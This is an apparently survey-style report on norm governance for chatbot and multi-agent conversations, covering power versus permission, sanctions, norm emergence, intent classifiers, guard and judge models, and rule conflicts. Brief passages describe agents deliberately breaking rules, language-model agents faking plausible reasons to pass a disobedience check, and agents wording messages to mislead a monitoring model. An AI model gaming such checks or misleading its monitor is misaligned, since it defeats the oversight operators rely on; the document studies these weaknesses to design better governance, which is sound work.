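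Artikis and Sergot show how software can distinguish power from permission, using NetBill, a protocol for buying digital goods. In one version, a merchant has the power to send a quote to any customer at any time, but has permission to send the same customer only ten unsolicited quotes. The merchant is fined for sending an eleventh, but that quote is still valid, and if the customer accepts it in time, the two have a contract.

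The published rules deduct nothing from a merchant whose account can't cover the fine, so a merchant with no money could go on advertising for free. Artikis and Sergot therefore also suspend a merchant's power to quote once it has sent a customer 100 unsolicited quotes. A merchant with no money could still send quotes 11 to 100 without penalty. The suspension is a sanction, but it makes later quotes void, like the void bids in the regimented auction.

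Permission without power is useful too. In a stricter version of NetBill, merchants have the power to quote only when a customer has asked. The first ten unsolicited quotes are permitted, but the customer cannot accept them, so they are only advertisements. A bank could likewise permit its expert in the investment chat to state a figure without giving it the power to bind the bank. If customers could see this rule, they could tell an estimate from a promise.

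### Sorting deliberate violations

If agents can break rules, the system needs a way to respond, and the same response won't suit every case. Slavkovik and colleagues presented a scheme for this at AAMAS 2026, the main academic conference on multi-agent systems. They define disobedience as intentional violation and distinguish four types:

| Type | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Direct violation | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to save time | A sanction, and possibly better monitoring |
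| Justified exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency | A record of the violation, but no sanction or a reduced one |
| Civil disobedience | Activists openly post banned images of breasts to promote cancer checks and breastfeeding | A sanction, and a record for whoever reviews the rules |
| Trolling | A car always speeds because its owner wants to show that fines don't matter | A sanction, and no influence on the review of the rules |

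An agent that broke a rule unintentionally and has a valid excuse gets a milder response. Its case may also prompt the operator to explain the rules better.

The scheme has separate stages for monitoring, assessment and response. In the investment chat, it would handle the certificate expert's interruption as follows:

1. **Monitoring.** The service determines which norms applied at that moment and finds that the expert broke the ban on interruptions.
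2. **Assessment.** It looks at the reason the expert gave, that its earlier figure was wrong, and checks this against the log. The reason must be relevant, consistent with the expert's account of what happened, and not contradicted by reliable evidence.
3. **Response.** It consults a separate enforcement policy. If the policy accepts corrections as a justification, the service waives the sanction.

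The violation stays on record even though the expert isn't punished, because the enforcement policy is separate from the norms. If the records contain many corrections, the operator has good evidence that the ban needs an exception.

The scheme distinguishes civil disobedience from trolling by what the agent says and does. Civil disobedience requires a public act, an explanation that passes the check, a declared protest against the rule, and a readiness to accept the sanction. Trolling requires a public act with no reason given, signs of provocation, and evidence that the agent wants the sanction. Anything that fits no other type counts as a direct violation.

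These tests look easy to game. A troll who offers any reason no longer meets the definition of a troll. If the reason passes the check and the troll declares a protest and accepts the sanction, the case goes into the record for reform. An agent built on a language model can easily produce plausible reasons. The damage is limited because both types receive a sanction, but reviewers could have to read many insincere protests. Conversely, a sincere protester who contests the sanction falls into the class of direct violations, and the objection to the rule may get lost.

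Slavkovik and colleagues have not built or tested the scheme. They argue that a toy version would have taught them little beyond what conceptual analysis did. They also assume that the institution makes no mistakes, and leave appeals against its decisions to future work.

### Agents that weigh norms in their plans

An agent can disobey for a reason only if it is able to weigh a norm against its other aims. Slavkovik and colleagues adapt a method from the philosopher Chris Tucker. The agent compares its options in pairs and gives each reason two weights. The *justifying weight* (JW) measures how far the reason supports an option, and the *requiring weight* (RW) how far it counts against the alternative. The tests are:

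```
a is acceptable against b   iff   JW(a ∥ b) ≥ RW(b ∥ a)
a is decisive against b     iff   RW(a ∥ b) > JW(b ∥ a)
```

In the worked example, an activist decides whether to post a banned health image openly or to obey the ban. The reasons for posting are public health, pressure for reform and personal integrity, which have a total justifying weight of 8 and a total requiring weight of 5. The reasons for obeying are the risk of losing the account and the value of general compliance, which have a total justifying weight of 4 and a total requiring weight of 3. Posting openly is acceptable because its justifying weight (8) is at least the requiring weight of obeying (3), and decisive because its requiring weight (5) is more than the justifying weight of obeying (4).

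The weights are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If the risk of losing the account had a justifying weight of 3 instead of 2, the total for obeying would rise to 5. Protest would still be acceptable but no longer decisive, and obeying would also be acceptable. The method describes a way of reasoning clearly, but it gives a designer no way to choose the weights.

Agents that plan around norms also plan around penalties, and a harsher penalty can lead to more violations. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen mention an argument by Cesare Beccaria, the eighteenth-century legal reformer, that severe penalties for minor offences increase the total number of violations. Someone who already faces the full penalty has no further reason to hold back. For example, if a single interruption got a calculating expert banned for the day, it would put everything it had to say into that one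 message.

Kibble (2007), in *Norms and accountability in multi-agent societies*, treats a norm as a limit on which conclusions an agent may draw, rather than as one more goal. For example, a bank employee going to work may conclude that he should wear a necktie, but not if today is "Dress-down Friday". The norm is the whole pattern of acceptable reasoning, including its exceptions. An agent can use the norm to choose an action and to justify it afterwards. Kibble's formal model represents an agent's norms as a subset of the inferences it can make, but doesn't explain how to choose the subset.

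### Norms without an authority

Everything so far assumes that an institution monitors the agents and punishes violations. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) lists two alternatives: some agents enforce norms on the others, or each agent enforces them on itself. These alternatives would matter in the investment chat if the rival banks couldn't agree on who should run the governance service.

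Kibble relies on peer pressure. Software agents feel no shame, so he proposes two practical penalties. With *ostracism*, an agent tells the offender that it will ignore the offender's messages for a set time, or until the offender justifies itself. With *blacklisting*, the agent reports the offence to agents it trusts, which may impose their own sanctions. Offenders may get a chance to explain themselves first, since an odd action can result from a misunderstanding or from following different norms.

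In the chat, the adviser could ignore the savings expert until it explains its interruption. This needs no central service, but a bank could blacklist its competitor on a false charge. Another drawback, according to *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015), is that the agents' programmers have to implement the monitoring and enforcement themselves. The rules then depend on every programmer's cooperation again.

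Kibble applies these penalties to norms of communication. In his account, an agent that asserts something commits itself to defending it if challenged. *Norms of Conversation in a Framework for Agent Communication Languages* (Agerri, 2007), a paper for the same seminar, also connects norms with the formal languages in which agents exchange messages. Kibble's norms require more than taking turns. By his standard, an expert that answers promptly and in turn still breaks a norm if it can't say how it arrived at R$38,600.

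Norms can also arise among the agents themselves. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013) describes a common contrast between legal norms, which an authority imposes from above, and social norms, which emerge from below. Ren, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies*, tried to produce social norms among agents run by language models in a simulated town called Smallville. Some agents began as "norm entrepreneurs", with personal norms such as "no smoking indoors" that they wanted others to adopt. Agents picked up norms by talking to and watching each other. They checked each new norm for duplicates and conflicts before accepting it, and considered their norms when planning.

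Social norms emerged in every run. All the agents came to accept and follow some norms, and conflicts almost disappeared. One agent, a habitual smoker, gradually accepted the ban on smoking indoors and later reminded another agent of it. Norms about what people ought to do spread more easily than norms about what people usually do.

Ren and colleagues gave some agents norms to promote and instructed all of them to look out for norms, so the norms did not emerge entirely spontaneously. The checks test whether a new norm is consistent with the agent's existing ones, not whether it is good. Three banks' bots could presumably agree in the same way never to mention each other's fees. Each agent also keeps its own list of norms, so a customer or regulator has no single document to inspect.

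### Where IBM's governance service fits

The IBM group took much of its vocabulary from this research, including roles and the three kinds of norm. But its governance service enforces prohibitions by regimentation alone. The published conversation rules contain no sanctions, even for obligations, which are the strongest kind of norm in the notation. A bot that stays silent when it should answer therefore faces no consequence.

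The rules also leave out power, since they either allow a message or don't, with no way to mark it as forbidden but valid. They leave out reasons too, since a bot can't explain why it needs to speak. The notation does rely on constitutive norms, but they are hidden in the software behind its variables. For instance, mentioning a participant counts as choosing the next speaker because the variable `$receivers` works that way. A designer who wanted "you two" to count as addressing both experts would have to change that software.

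These omissions are reasonable for the travel chats on which the group tested its rules. The service had to stop six bots from all answering at once, the bots came from one team, and a wrongly blocked message did the user little harm. The omissions would matter more in the investment chat. Under rule CR-A3, an expert that noticed its mistake one second after sending the wrong figure would have to wait for the couple to reply before correcting the figure.

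## How can the service tell what a natural-language utterance does?

A norm that lets experts correct their own figures works only if the governance service can recognise a correction. A formal message would have one field for the speech act, `correct`, and another for the new figure. Norms refer to speech acts, topics and addressees, but in a chat the service receives only text. The certificate expert might write "Sorry, make that 37,700", and the service would have to work out what the bot is correcting.

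The chat platform supplies the sender, the time and usually the sender's role. The service has to infer the rest. In CognIA's test script, for example, a simulated user asks what R$10,000 would earn in five years and then writes "how about 15 years?" Before a norm about requests for a simulation can apply, the service has to establish:

- **The speech act.** The user is asking for a calculation, although the same words could introduce a suggestion.
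- **The topic.** The user means savings accounts and certificates but names neither.
- **The addressee.** The question is for the adviser, which passes it on to the experts.
- **The values.** The period is 15 years, and the sum is in an earlier message.

If the service gets each of these right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all four right only 81% of the time.

### A classifier trained on 659 sentences

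In 2017, de Bayser and colleagues divided this work among several components of CognIA. One analyses the grammar of a sentence and replaces its figures with placeholders, so that a request to invest 10,000 for three years looks the same as a request about any other sum and period. It handles only one sum and one period per message. A small dictionary detects the topic. A classifier then assigns an *intent*, such as asking what a certificate of deposit is. An intent is more specific than a speech act.

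The team found no public collection of financial questions in Portuguese, so it made its own. It started with 124 questions from a study in which a person secretly played the software, and gradually expanded them to 659 sentences in 63 intent classes. The classifier represented each sentence by the average of its *word vectors*, lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts. A support vector machine, a standard method for learning boundaries between classes, assigned the right intent 95% of the time. A simpler method, which copies the class of the most similar known sentence, reached 80%.

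This was a good result for so little data, but it probably overstates how well the classifier works. The team tested the classifier on each sentence after training it on the other 658. Sentences in such a collection tend to resemble each other, and the placeholders make them more alike, so the test is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle messages from new users. Averaging the word vectors also discards word order, so "Is the certificate better than savings?" and "Is savings better than the certificate?" have the same average.

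The 95% also doesn't cover the features that CognIA's norms test, which are the speech act, the topic and whether the message mentions a bot. The paper gives no accuracy for any of these. Speech acts seem to get harder to recognise as the list grows. In *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks* (2026), the same kind of classifier reached 98% on a collection of dialogues with 9 speech acts, 85% on one with 52 and 68% on one with 78. The collections differ in other ways too, but these results still give designers good reason to write norms about a few broad speech acts.

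### Predicting who should reply

The travel chats of 2020 avoid speech acts altogether. The CR-B rules need only a prediction of who should speak next, and two models make it. A neural network reads the last two utterances and their senders. A simpler model ignores the text and counts how often each participant has followed the last two speakers. Each model reports its confidence, and the service chooses like this:

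```
network's choice      if the network's confidence >= k1
counting model's      if the network's confidence < k1
  choice                 and the counting model's >= k2
travel bot            otherwise
```

Suppose both thresholds are 0.8 and the user writes "I need to reach the station by five". The network's top prediction is the taxi bot, with a confidence of 0.55, and the counting model's is the train bot, with 0.6. Neither reaches 0.8, so the turn goes to the travel bot. The automaton receives only the name of the chosen bot, so it blocks the other bots regardless of how confident the prediction was.

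De Bayser and colleagues tested the service on the 6,138 travel dialogues with added wrong replies, and reported these results:

| Method | What it decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules alone | Whether each message may pass | 76.00% |
| Counting model | Who speaks next | 84.39% |
| Always choosing the previous speaker but one | Who speaks next | 86.49% |
| Neural network | Who speaks next | 92.34% |
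| Models and rules combined, thresholds of 0.8 | Whether each message may pass | 95.65% |
| Models and rules combined, thresholds of 0.9 | Whether each message may pass | 91.74% |

The combination scores well above the network, but the two scores measure different tasks. The network picks one of seven participants. In these dialogues the user always follows a bot, so half of the network's predictions are easy. If it gets all of those right, it picks the right bot after about 85% of the user's messages.

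The same network would score higher if it decided whether each message may pass. Every message from the user draws six replies, of which one is right. When the network picks the wrong bot, the service passes one wrong reply and blocks the right one. It still blocks the other four wrong replies and permits the user's own message, so it makes only two errors in seven decisions:

```
user messages with the wrong bot picked:  2 × (100% − 92.34%) = 15.3%
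wrong decisions:                          15.3% × 2/7         =  4.4%
accuracy at passing and blocking:         100% − 4.4%         = 95.6%
```

This is almost exactly the combination's 95.65%, so the rules and the counting model may have added next to nothing to the network.

De Bayser and colleagues don't explain which decisions they counted, but two of their other results fit this calculation. The hand-written rules pass the first reply to an unaddressed question, whichever bot sends it. If the six replies arrive in random order, those rules should score 76.2%, close to the reported 76.00%. For the combination, the calculation gives an F1 score, which balances wrongly passed against wrongly blocked messages, of 0.924, and the reported score is 0.9240.

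A service that blocked every bot would leave users with no answers, yet by the same measure it would score 85.7%, or 83.3% on the bots' replies alone. Both scores are higher than that of the hand-written rules.

The counting model should have helped, because it was right in about a third of the cases the network got wrong. The printed formula may explain why it didn't. It uses the counting model only when that model's confidence is below the first threshold and at or above the second, which is impossible if the thresholds are equal. This is probably a misprint, but if the software worked the same way, it never used the counting model.

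A stricter threshold is safer only if the fallback is a good one. Raising the thresholds to 0.9 sends more messages to the fallback, the travel bot, which is the right choice less than one time in ten. By the same arithmetic, the share of user messages sent to the wrong bot rises from 15% to 29%.

The test data are also artificial. *Learning Multi-Party Turn-Taking Models from Dialogue Logs* describes how the team relabelled the dialogues for several bots, using dictionaries and classifiers to decide which bot "sent" each reply. The network therefore learned partly to reproduce the labels of other software. The team also tried its models on scripts from an American sitcom, where the topic is a poor guide to who speaks next, and none beat the simple method of choosing the second-to-last speaker.

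### How errors add up

The longer a conversation runs, the more likely the service is to misread at least one message. If it reads each message correctly with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, it reads all *n* messages correctly with probability *pⁿ*. At 95% accuracy per message, it reads every message in a 16-message dialogue correctly only 44% of the time. To do so 90% of the time, it would need 99.3% accuracy per message.

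Errors are rarely independent, however. In the travel chats, one bad prediction causes two errors, because the service lets a wrong reply through and blocks the right one. An average dialogue has about eight user messages, so if the service picks the wrong bot for 15% of messages, it gets every message to the right bot in only about 27% of dialogues. A misreading can also affect later messages. If the service misses the husband's "yes" in the investment chat, it keeps the adviser silent until somebody repeats the agreement.

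A single accuracy figure also does not show which kind of error the service makes. According to the calculation above, the combination blocks about 15% of right replies but passes only 3% of wrong ones. Its accuracy of 95.65% is high mainly because most of the replies in the test are wrong and easy to block.

When most messages are acceptable, a service that is usually right can still block more harmless messages than violations. Suppose 2% of messages break a rule, and the service judges both harmless messages and violations correctly 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 messages, it would catch 18 of the 20 violations but also block 98 harmless messages, so more than four in five blocked messages would be harmless.

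The rate of false alarms can vary widely between *guard models*, which are language models trained to flag unacceptable text. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested several on conversations about data protection. One version of Granite Guardian flagged 82% of the acceptable conversations on average, LlamaGuard 4 flagged 0.3%, and a version of ShieldGemma flagged none. Flagging none is not necessarily good, since a model that never flags anything would get the same result.

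A designer who knows what each error costs can set the threshold accordingly. The service should block a message if

```
P(violation) × cost of passing a violation
    >  P(no violation) × cost of blocking a good message
```

If blocking a genuine correction does nine times as much harm as letting an interruption through, the service should block an utterance only when it is more than 90% sure that it is an interruption. The service must therefore pass its confidence to the rules, which the travel service does not do.

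### Language models and addressees

Language models can use much more of a conversation than the 2020 network could, but recognising addressees is still difficult. Inoue, Lala and colleagues (2025) found in *An LLM Benchmark for Addressee Recognition in Multi-modal Multi-party Dialogue* that only about 20% of turns in three-person discussions explicitly indicated an addressee. GPT-4o's accuracy at recognising addressees was only slightly above chance.

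*Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (Fukuda, Kano and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from later models on four-person design meetings. Always naming the whole group as the addressee would have been right 47.6% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received sound and video as well as text, reached 55.7%, and a support vector machine trained for the task reached 56.4%. On a subset of two meetings, people scored 66.6% and Gemini scored 61.4%. Language models that read only text predicted the next speaker better than people did, though the people were not native speakers of English.

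When one text model, Qwen3-14B, was not given the earlier utterances, its accuracy at identifying addressees fell from 52.3% to 42.5%. Its accuracy improved with more context, up to about 40 earlier utterances. Some of the remaining errors are probably unavoidable, because the trained annotators who labelled the meetings agreed only moderately about who was addressing whom. Addressees should be easier to identify in a chat with three bots that have names and separate subjects.

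*Know Your Role, Take Your Turn* (Jin, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on scripts from television series. In the Chinese scripts, GPT-5 mini identified exactly the right addressees for 73% of utterances, and for 79% when the prompt described the characters' relationships. The improvement is encouraging for governance services, which already keep a list of who has which role.

Every model had the most trouble with utterances that mention somebody other than the addressee. For example, if the wife writes to her husband, "The savings expert seems slow today," a rule that treats every mention as an address would wrongly oblige the savings expert, a bot, to reply.

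Jin and colleagues also asked the models, for each character in turn, whether that character could plausibly speak next. These answers show how the models might perform as gatekeepers:

| Model and scripts | "Yes" for the actual next speaker | "Yes" for the other characters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, Chinese | 81% | 70% |
| GPT-5 mini, Chinese, with relationships | 85% | 66% |
| gpt-oss-120b, English | 99.7% | 99.5% |
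| LLaMA 3.1 8B, English | 26% | 24% |

As a gatekeeper, gpt-oss-120b would let almost everybody speak, while LLaMA would block almost everybody. The test is somewhat unfair because several characters could often plausibly speak next, but the script records only one. The models were also small or no longer among the strongest, so the best current ones would probably do better. Training LLaMA on the Chinese scripts raised its accuracy at identifying addressees from 61% to 81%.

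### Checking messages against written rules

A language model can also judge directly whether a message breaks a rule. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) trains guard models that take the user's own rules as input, whereas older ones could detect only a fixed list of harms. The new models can also explain their verdicts. As in a governance service, the rules are separate from the program that applies them, but they can be written in ordinary language.

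Small models of this kind are right about nine times in ten. The one in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025), which checks records of an agent's actions against a policy, reached 90.1% accuracy and took 22.5 milliseconds per example. Guard models trained only for general safety mostly scored below 60%.

Identifying which rules a message breaks is harder than detecting that it breaks any. With lists of 51 to 100 rules, a model in *AdaGuard* (2026) judged correctly whether there was a violation in 88.4% of cases, but identified the exact set of broken rules in only 77.2%. The lower accuracy is acceptable if a service only blocks messages, but not if it imposes sanctions, because it then has to tell the agent which rule it broke.

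These averages are a poor guide to any particular rule. *BARRED* (2026) looked for rules to study in the test set that Hoover and colleagues published, but only two of the 278 rules there had at least 20 labelled dialogues and at least one violation. One of them, a typical conversation rule, requires a fixed reply when a user repeats or rephrases a message three times. A designer who wants to know how well a model enforces such a rule has to collect examples of it.

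### Inferring norms that nobody wrote down

Writing rules takes expert knowledge, so a service that could learn them from transcripts would be useful. *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs* (Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield, 2024) proposed that agents use language models to discover norms, because agents in open systems can't know all the norms in advance. Two later experiments indicate how well this works.

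*MINDS* (Sahu, Som and colleagues, 2025) studied 31 real conversations in which one person spoke Mandarin or Spanish and the other English. Annotators labelled each turn with a category of social norm, such as requesting, thanking or criticising, and noted whether the speaker followed or violated the norm. The paper's system first describes an utterance by its intention, the relationship between the speakers, its wording and its situation. It then retrieves matching passages from a document about norms and prompts a language model to judge the utterance.

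The best version identified the category correctly for 70.4% of utterances and judged correctly whether the speaker had followed the norm for 63.6%. An answer probably counts toward the second score only if the category is also right. Otherwise, a program that always answered "followed" might have scored higher, because violations were rare.

A single label per message is not enough. For example, the annotators labelled "I want the junior surgeon who performed the operation to be fired" as both an acceptable request and a criticism that violates a norm. A service that recognised only the request would have allowed the message.

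In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) had three agents debate exam questions. Two of them follow a hidden norm, such as including a check mark or replacing "and" with the invented word "drendal". The third is a newcomer that gets no document describing the norm. Whenever it breaks the norm, the others reply "No response." and withhold their reasoning. The newcomer scores better with their help, so it has a reason to learn the norm. The 48 norms are deliberately pointless, so that no model could know them from its training.

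Remembering the last ten debates was not enough for the newcomer to follow the norm, even when it ran on a much stronger model. Wynn and colleagues then added a component that studies the transcripts and edits the newcomer's messages to fit the norm. The newcomer followed the norm 69% of the time on average when this component used Gemma 4 31B, but only 35% when it used GPT-5 Nano. It followed norms that called for a small insertion, such as a symbol, most often, at 61%, and norms that required a word to appear an exact number of times only 17% of the time.

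The models were also bad at distinguishing norms from habits. In a further test, the established agents had personal quirks that nobody enforced. The better a model followed the real norm, the more of these quirks it copied. Wynn and colleagues then limited answers to 200 words and gave the agents quirks that used up many words, such as opening with a sonnet. Most models kept the quirks and did worse on both the norm and the exam questions.

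A governance service that made this mistake would enforce habits as if they were rules. In the investment chat, both experts begin their estimates with "Sure", so a service that learned its norms from that transcript might block an expert that left the word out. Models could still be useful for suggesting norms if a person reviews the norms before the service enforces them.

### A judge, or a reader with a formal checker

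A governance service can use a language model as a *judge* or as a *reader*. A judge receives the rules and the conversation and returns a verdict. A reader only turns the text into facts, such as `answer(savings_bot, adviser, 38000)`, and a formal checker tests these against the rules.

*PolicyGuard* (2026) uses a judge model to supervise a customer service agent. In the strict version, the judge must mark each policy requirement as met or not met before the agent may act, and one unmet requirement blocks the action. The prompt instructs the judge to rely only on values that the company's systems have confirmed, not on the customer's claims. When the judge blocks an action, it also sends the agent an explanation of what is wrong and what to do next, which should make the agent less likely to try the same action again.

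Systems that translate utterances into a formal language and check them against rules existed before current language models. *Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues with a MAS* (Dyoub, Costantini and colleagues, 2021) describes a prototype that translates the replies of customer service staff and chatbots into logical facts. A solver then compares the facts with the company's code of conduct. The translator could handle only simple sentences and a small vocabulary.

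Language models largely remove that limit. In *interwhen* (2026), a model turns a written policy into code in advance. While an agent works, a model fills in the values the code needs, such as where a refund is going and how the customer originally paid, and the code compares them.

*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) applies a similar method to an in-car assistant and adds a ledger of everything the driver has asked for. If the assistant drafts a reply that claims success, the software checks the ledger for unfinished requests before the driver hears the reply. This check helps to enforce obligations, which a filter alone cannot do.

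To apply the rule about repeated messages, a model acting as judge has to recognise that three differently worded messages mean the same thing, keep count and check the reply. A model acting as reader only has to decide whether two messages mean the same thing, and ordinary code does the counting. A formal checker always reaches the same verdict from the same facts, and the log records which fact determined that verdict.

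The checker can't detect the reader's mistakes. If the reader records "Sorry, make that 37,700" as a new offer instead of a correction, the checker applies its rules correctly to the wrong record and blocks the message. Even a correct extraction may not settle whether an agent has followed the rules. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) describes a formal check that tests whether an agent's information supports its action. The check is exact for the facts it receives, but a well-supported action can still break a rule.

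Translating the rules can also introduce errors. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) translates policies into Datalog, a logical language for querying facts, and warns about rules that never match anything. For example, a rule about messages from an `expert` has no effect if the platform labels every bot `assistant`, and the software reports no error. As a final check, the method compares the translated policy's verdicts on recorded decisions with those of a language-model judge. Human verdicts would be a stronger test, because the translator and the judge use the same model and may misread the policy in the same way and so agree.

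A judge suits rules that don't break down into facts. For a rule such as "experts must not pressure customers", a reader would have to record whether a message contains pressure, which is already the whole judgement. A formal checker is better for turn-taking, deadlines and numerical limits. Both designs can be manipulated, since an agent can word a message to mislead the model that reads it.

A simple way for software to guard against misreading is to show people what it has understood. The adviser in the investment chat does this when it asks the experts to simulate R$35,000 over two years. It repeats the amount and the period where the couple can see them, so they can object to a mistake before anyone calculates a return.

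## How can a set of rules be tested before it is used?

A service that understands every message can still go wrong if its rules contradict each other. The rules that de Bayser and colleagues published for their travel chats do so when a user mentions two bots at once. Suppose the user writes "Hotel bot and taxi bot, what do you have for Friday?" Read literally, the rules apply like this:

1. CR-A1 permits the user to reply to any utterance, including this one.
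2. The message mentions the hotel bot. CR-A2 therefore obliges the hotel bot to reply and prohibits everyone else from replying, including the taxi bot and the user.
3. The message also mentions the taxi bot, so CR-A2 applies a second time. It obliges the taxi bot to reply and prohibits everyone else, including the hotel bot and the user.

| Participant | Norms for writing | Norms against writing |
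|---|---|---|
| Hotel bot | Obligation from its own mention | Prohibition from the taxi bot's mention |
| Taxi bot | Obligation from its own mention | Prohibition from the hotel bot's mention |
| User | Permission from CR-A1 | Prohibitions from both mentions |
| Other bots | None | Prohibitions from both mentions |

The user's conflict arises even if the message mentions only one bot.

The outcome depends on which norms the program tests first. If prohibitions take precedence, nobody may write and the chat stops. If obligations and permissions take precedence, both bots answer and the user can carry on, which is surely what the designers wanted. Their interpreter may well do this, since the variable `$receivers` can hold several agents, but the wording of the rule doesn't specify it. The travel dialogues could not have exposed the problem, because each user message there has exactly one right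 reply. It would come up constantly in the investment chat, where CognIA's adviser addresses both experts by name in a single message whenever it requests a simulation.

In formal logic, a conflict does more damage. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) points out that in deontic logic, the logic of obligation, a single conflict can make everything obligatory. If `p` stands for "the hotel bot replies", the usual derivation is short:

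```
O(p) and O(¬p)     the hotel bot must reply and must not reply
O(p ∧ ¬p)          two obligations combine into one
O(q)               a contradiction implies any statement q
```

The hotel bot would then also have to book a hundred rooms. An automaton doesn't make such inferences, but software that reasons about norms needs one method for detecting and containing conflicts and another for deciding which norm takes precedence.

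### Repairing a conflict

The simplest repair is to give one norm priority over another. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (Joyce, 2020) describes three traditional policies, which give priority to the more recent norm, the norm from the higher authority, or the more specific norm. The philosopher John Horty's example of the third policy uses two rules of table manners: don't eat with your fingers, but if you are served asparagus, eat it with your fingers.

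None of the three policies resolves the double mention, because both obligations and both prohibitions come from the same rule, author and message. If the software processed mentions from left to right and preferred the newer norms, only the taxi bot could answer, because the user named it last. Specificity doesn't resolve the user's conflict either, because CR-A1 is about a more specific participant and CR-A2 is about a more specific kind of message.

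Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, go further and call the preference for specific norms a red herring. Suppose you must cook on Monday and may not cook vegetables in the morning. You can follow both norms by cooking something else, so the second doesn't override the first, though it may seem to because it is more specific. When norms do conflict, their calculus gives priority to the later one. If a host first makes an exception for asparagus and then forbids eating with fingers, the ban covers asparagus too.

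Letting a later statement override an earlier one makes sense for a person whose wishes change. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) describes a patient, Karli, who tells an assistant not to share her medical records and later allows it to tell her husband about her prescriptions. The later statement adds an exception, and repeating the general ban would cancel that exception. In a rule book, though, all the rules take effect together, and their order may only reflect how somebody numbered them.

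Another repair, called *curtailment*, is to narrow one of the norms. Joyce's example is a shop worker who may not disclose confidential information to other companies but must share information about a joint project with one of them. Curtailing the ban exempts only the joint project, whereas dropping it would leave all the company's confidential information unprotected.

For the CR rules, rewriting the condition seems best. CR-A2 could require every mentioned participant to reply and prohibit all other bots from replying. This removes both conflicts, because the ban no longer covers the user or a mentioned bot. But it exposes a third conflict. Once the hotel bot sends an answer that mentions no one, CR-A3 prohibits all bots from writing, including the taxi bot, which still has to answer. CR-A3 therefore needs an exception for bots with a pending obligation.

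Olson and colleagues (2024) object that long chains of such edits are hard to maintain. With seven rules, this difficulty is minor and worth accepting for a text whose literal meaning is the intended one. It would be more serious for an assistant that gets new instructions every day.

Narrowing a ban can also leave messages that no rule covers. The 2026 paper suggests default rules that prohibit sensitive acts, such as sharing a user's information, and permit harmless ones.

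### Properties worth checking

After fixing three conflicts, a designer can look for further problems by checking four properties, which cover much of what can go wrong. In the formulas below, `O`, `P` and `F` mean that participant *i* is obliged, permitted or forbidden to write. `AG` means "in every state the conversation can reach", and `EF` means "some continuation leads to".

```
no conflict:               AG ¬((O_i ∨ P_i) ∧ F_i)     for every i
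somebody may write:        AG (ended ∨ ¬F_1 ∨ ... ∨ ¬F_n)
obligations can be met:    AG (O_i → EF reply_i)       for every i
the conversation can end:  AG EF ended
```

The first formula doesn't detect conflicts between two obligations. Joyce's shop worker must answer the phone immediately and also serve customers at the till, and can't do both when the phone rings. An expert bot would have the same conflict if it had to answer within two minutes but also wait for another bot that had crashed.

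The second property is too easy to satisfy. If CR-A1 outweighs all prohibitions, the user may always write, so the property holds even in a chat where every bot is blocked. A more useful version requires that at least one bot be allowed to write whenever a question is unanswered.

The third formula has a similar gap. Suppose the designer has rewritten CR-A2 but not CR-A3, and the taxi bot's obligation stays pending after the hotel bot replies. If the user writes again without a mention, both bots are free to reply until one of them does, so the taxi bot can still meet its obligation. The formula is therefore true even though the taxi bot was silent when it should have replied. The designer should require that the taxi bot can reply before the user has to write again.

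CognIA's table of norms appears to violate the fourth property. In one row, all chatbots reply to any greeting, thank-you or goodbye, with no limit to the user's utterances. De Bayser and colleagues also explain that the bots answer "Hi" with "Hi". With three bots in the chat, one "bye" from the user would therefore lead to three goodbyes, each of which would trigger more, without end. The software may have avoided this loop, but the test dialogue printed in the paper doesn't show whether it did, because the simulated user says hello before the experts join and nobody says goodbye. The team therefore seems to have been optimistic in deciding not to check its norms for conflicts.

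### What a model checker can prove

A *model checker* is a program that explores every state an automaton can reach and tests whether a property holds in each. If the property fails, the program produces a sequence of events that leads to the failure, which shows the designer where to look.

Such a program can easily check the CR-A rules. The automaton reconstructed earlier has three states, and each of the six service bots either has a pending obligation or doesn't, so there are at most 3 × 2⁶ = 192 combinations. The checker would find the double mention after a single message.

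It would do so only if the model allowed a message to mention two bots. If a designer modelled `$receivers` as a single agent, the proof that conflicts never occur would be correct, but only for conversations in which each message mentions at most one bot. The proof also assumes that the software identifies each mention correctly and that the interpreter behaves as the model does.

*Towards Verifiable Multi-Agent Interaction Pattern Specification* (Tagliaferro, Lestingi and Rossi, 2024) presents LIrAs, a language for describing interactions among agents and people. It is meant for users who can't program. Its specifications translate into finite automata that software can verify, so designers don't have to build the automata by hand.

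### When messages can be delayed

A hub that handles one message at a time keeps the whole conversation in a single state. If agents write to each other directly, the state also includes every message in transit, and the number of states grows quickly. Three agents have six one-way channels. If there are two possible messages and each channel holds at most one, the channels can be in 3⁶ = 729 states. If each channel holds up to ten, there are about 7 × 10¹⁹ states, and if there is no limit, there are infinitely many.

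Unlimited queues can serve as unlimited memory, so even simple agents can together carry out any computation. Questions about their joint behaviour are therefore undecidable.

In Stutz and D'Osualdo's *An Automata-theoretic Basis for Specification and Type Checking of Multiparty Protocols* (2025), the designer writes one automaton for the global protocol, which describes the whole conversation. An algorithm then tries to split it into one automaton per participant, a step called *projection*. A projection is correct if the participants can never get stuck and together produce exactly the conversations that the global protocol allows, apart from reorderings that delays make unavoidable.

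A protocol's global automaton can look reasonable even when the protocol has no correct projection. In an example from the paper, an arbiter picks one of two candidates as leader and informs only the winner. The protocol works if the winner must then tell the loser, but not if the loser must tell the winner, because the loser has received no message and doesn't know that it lost.

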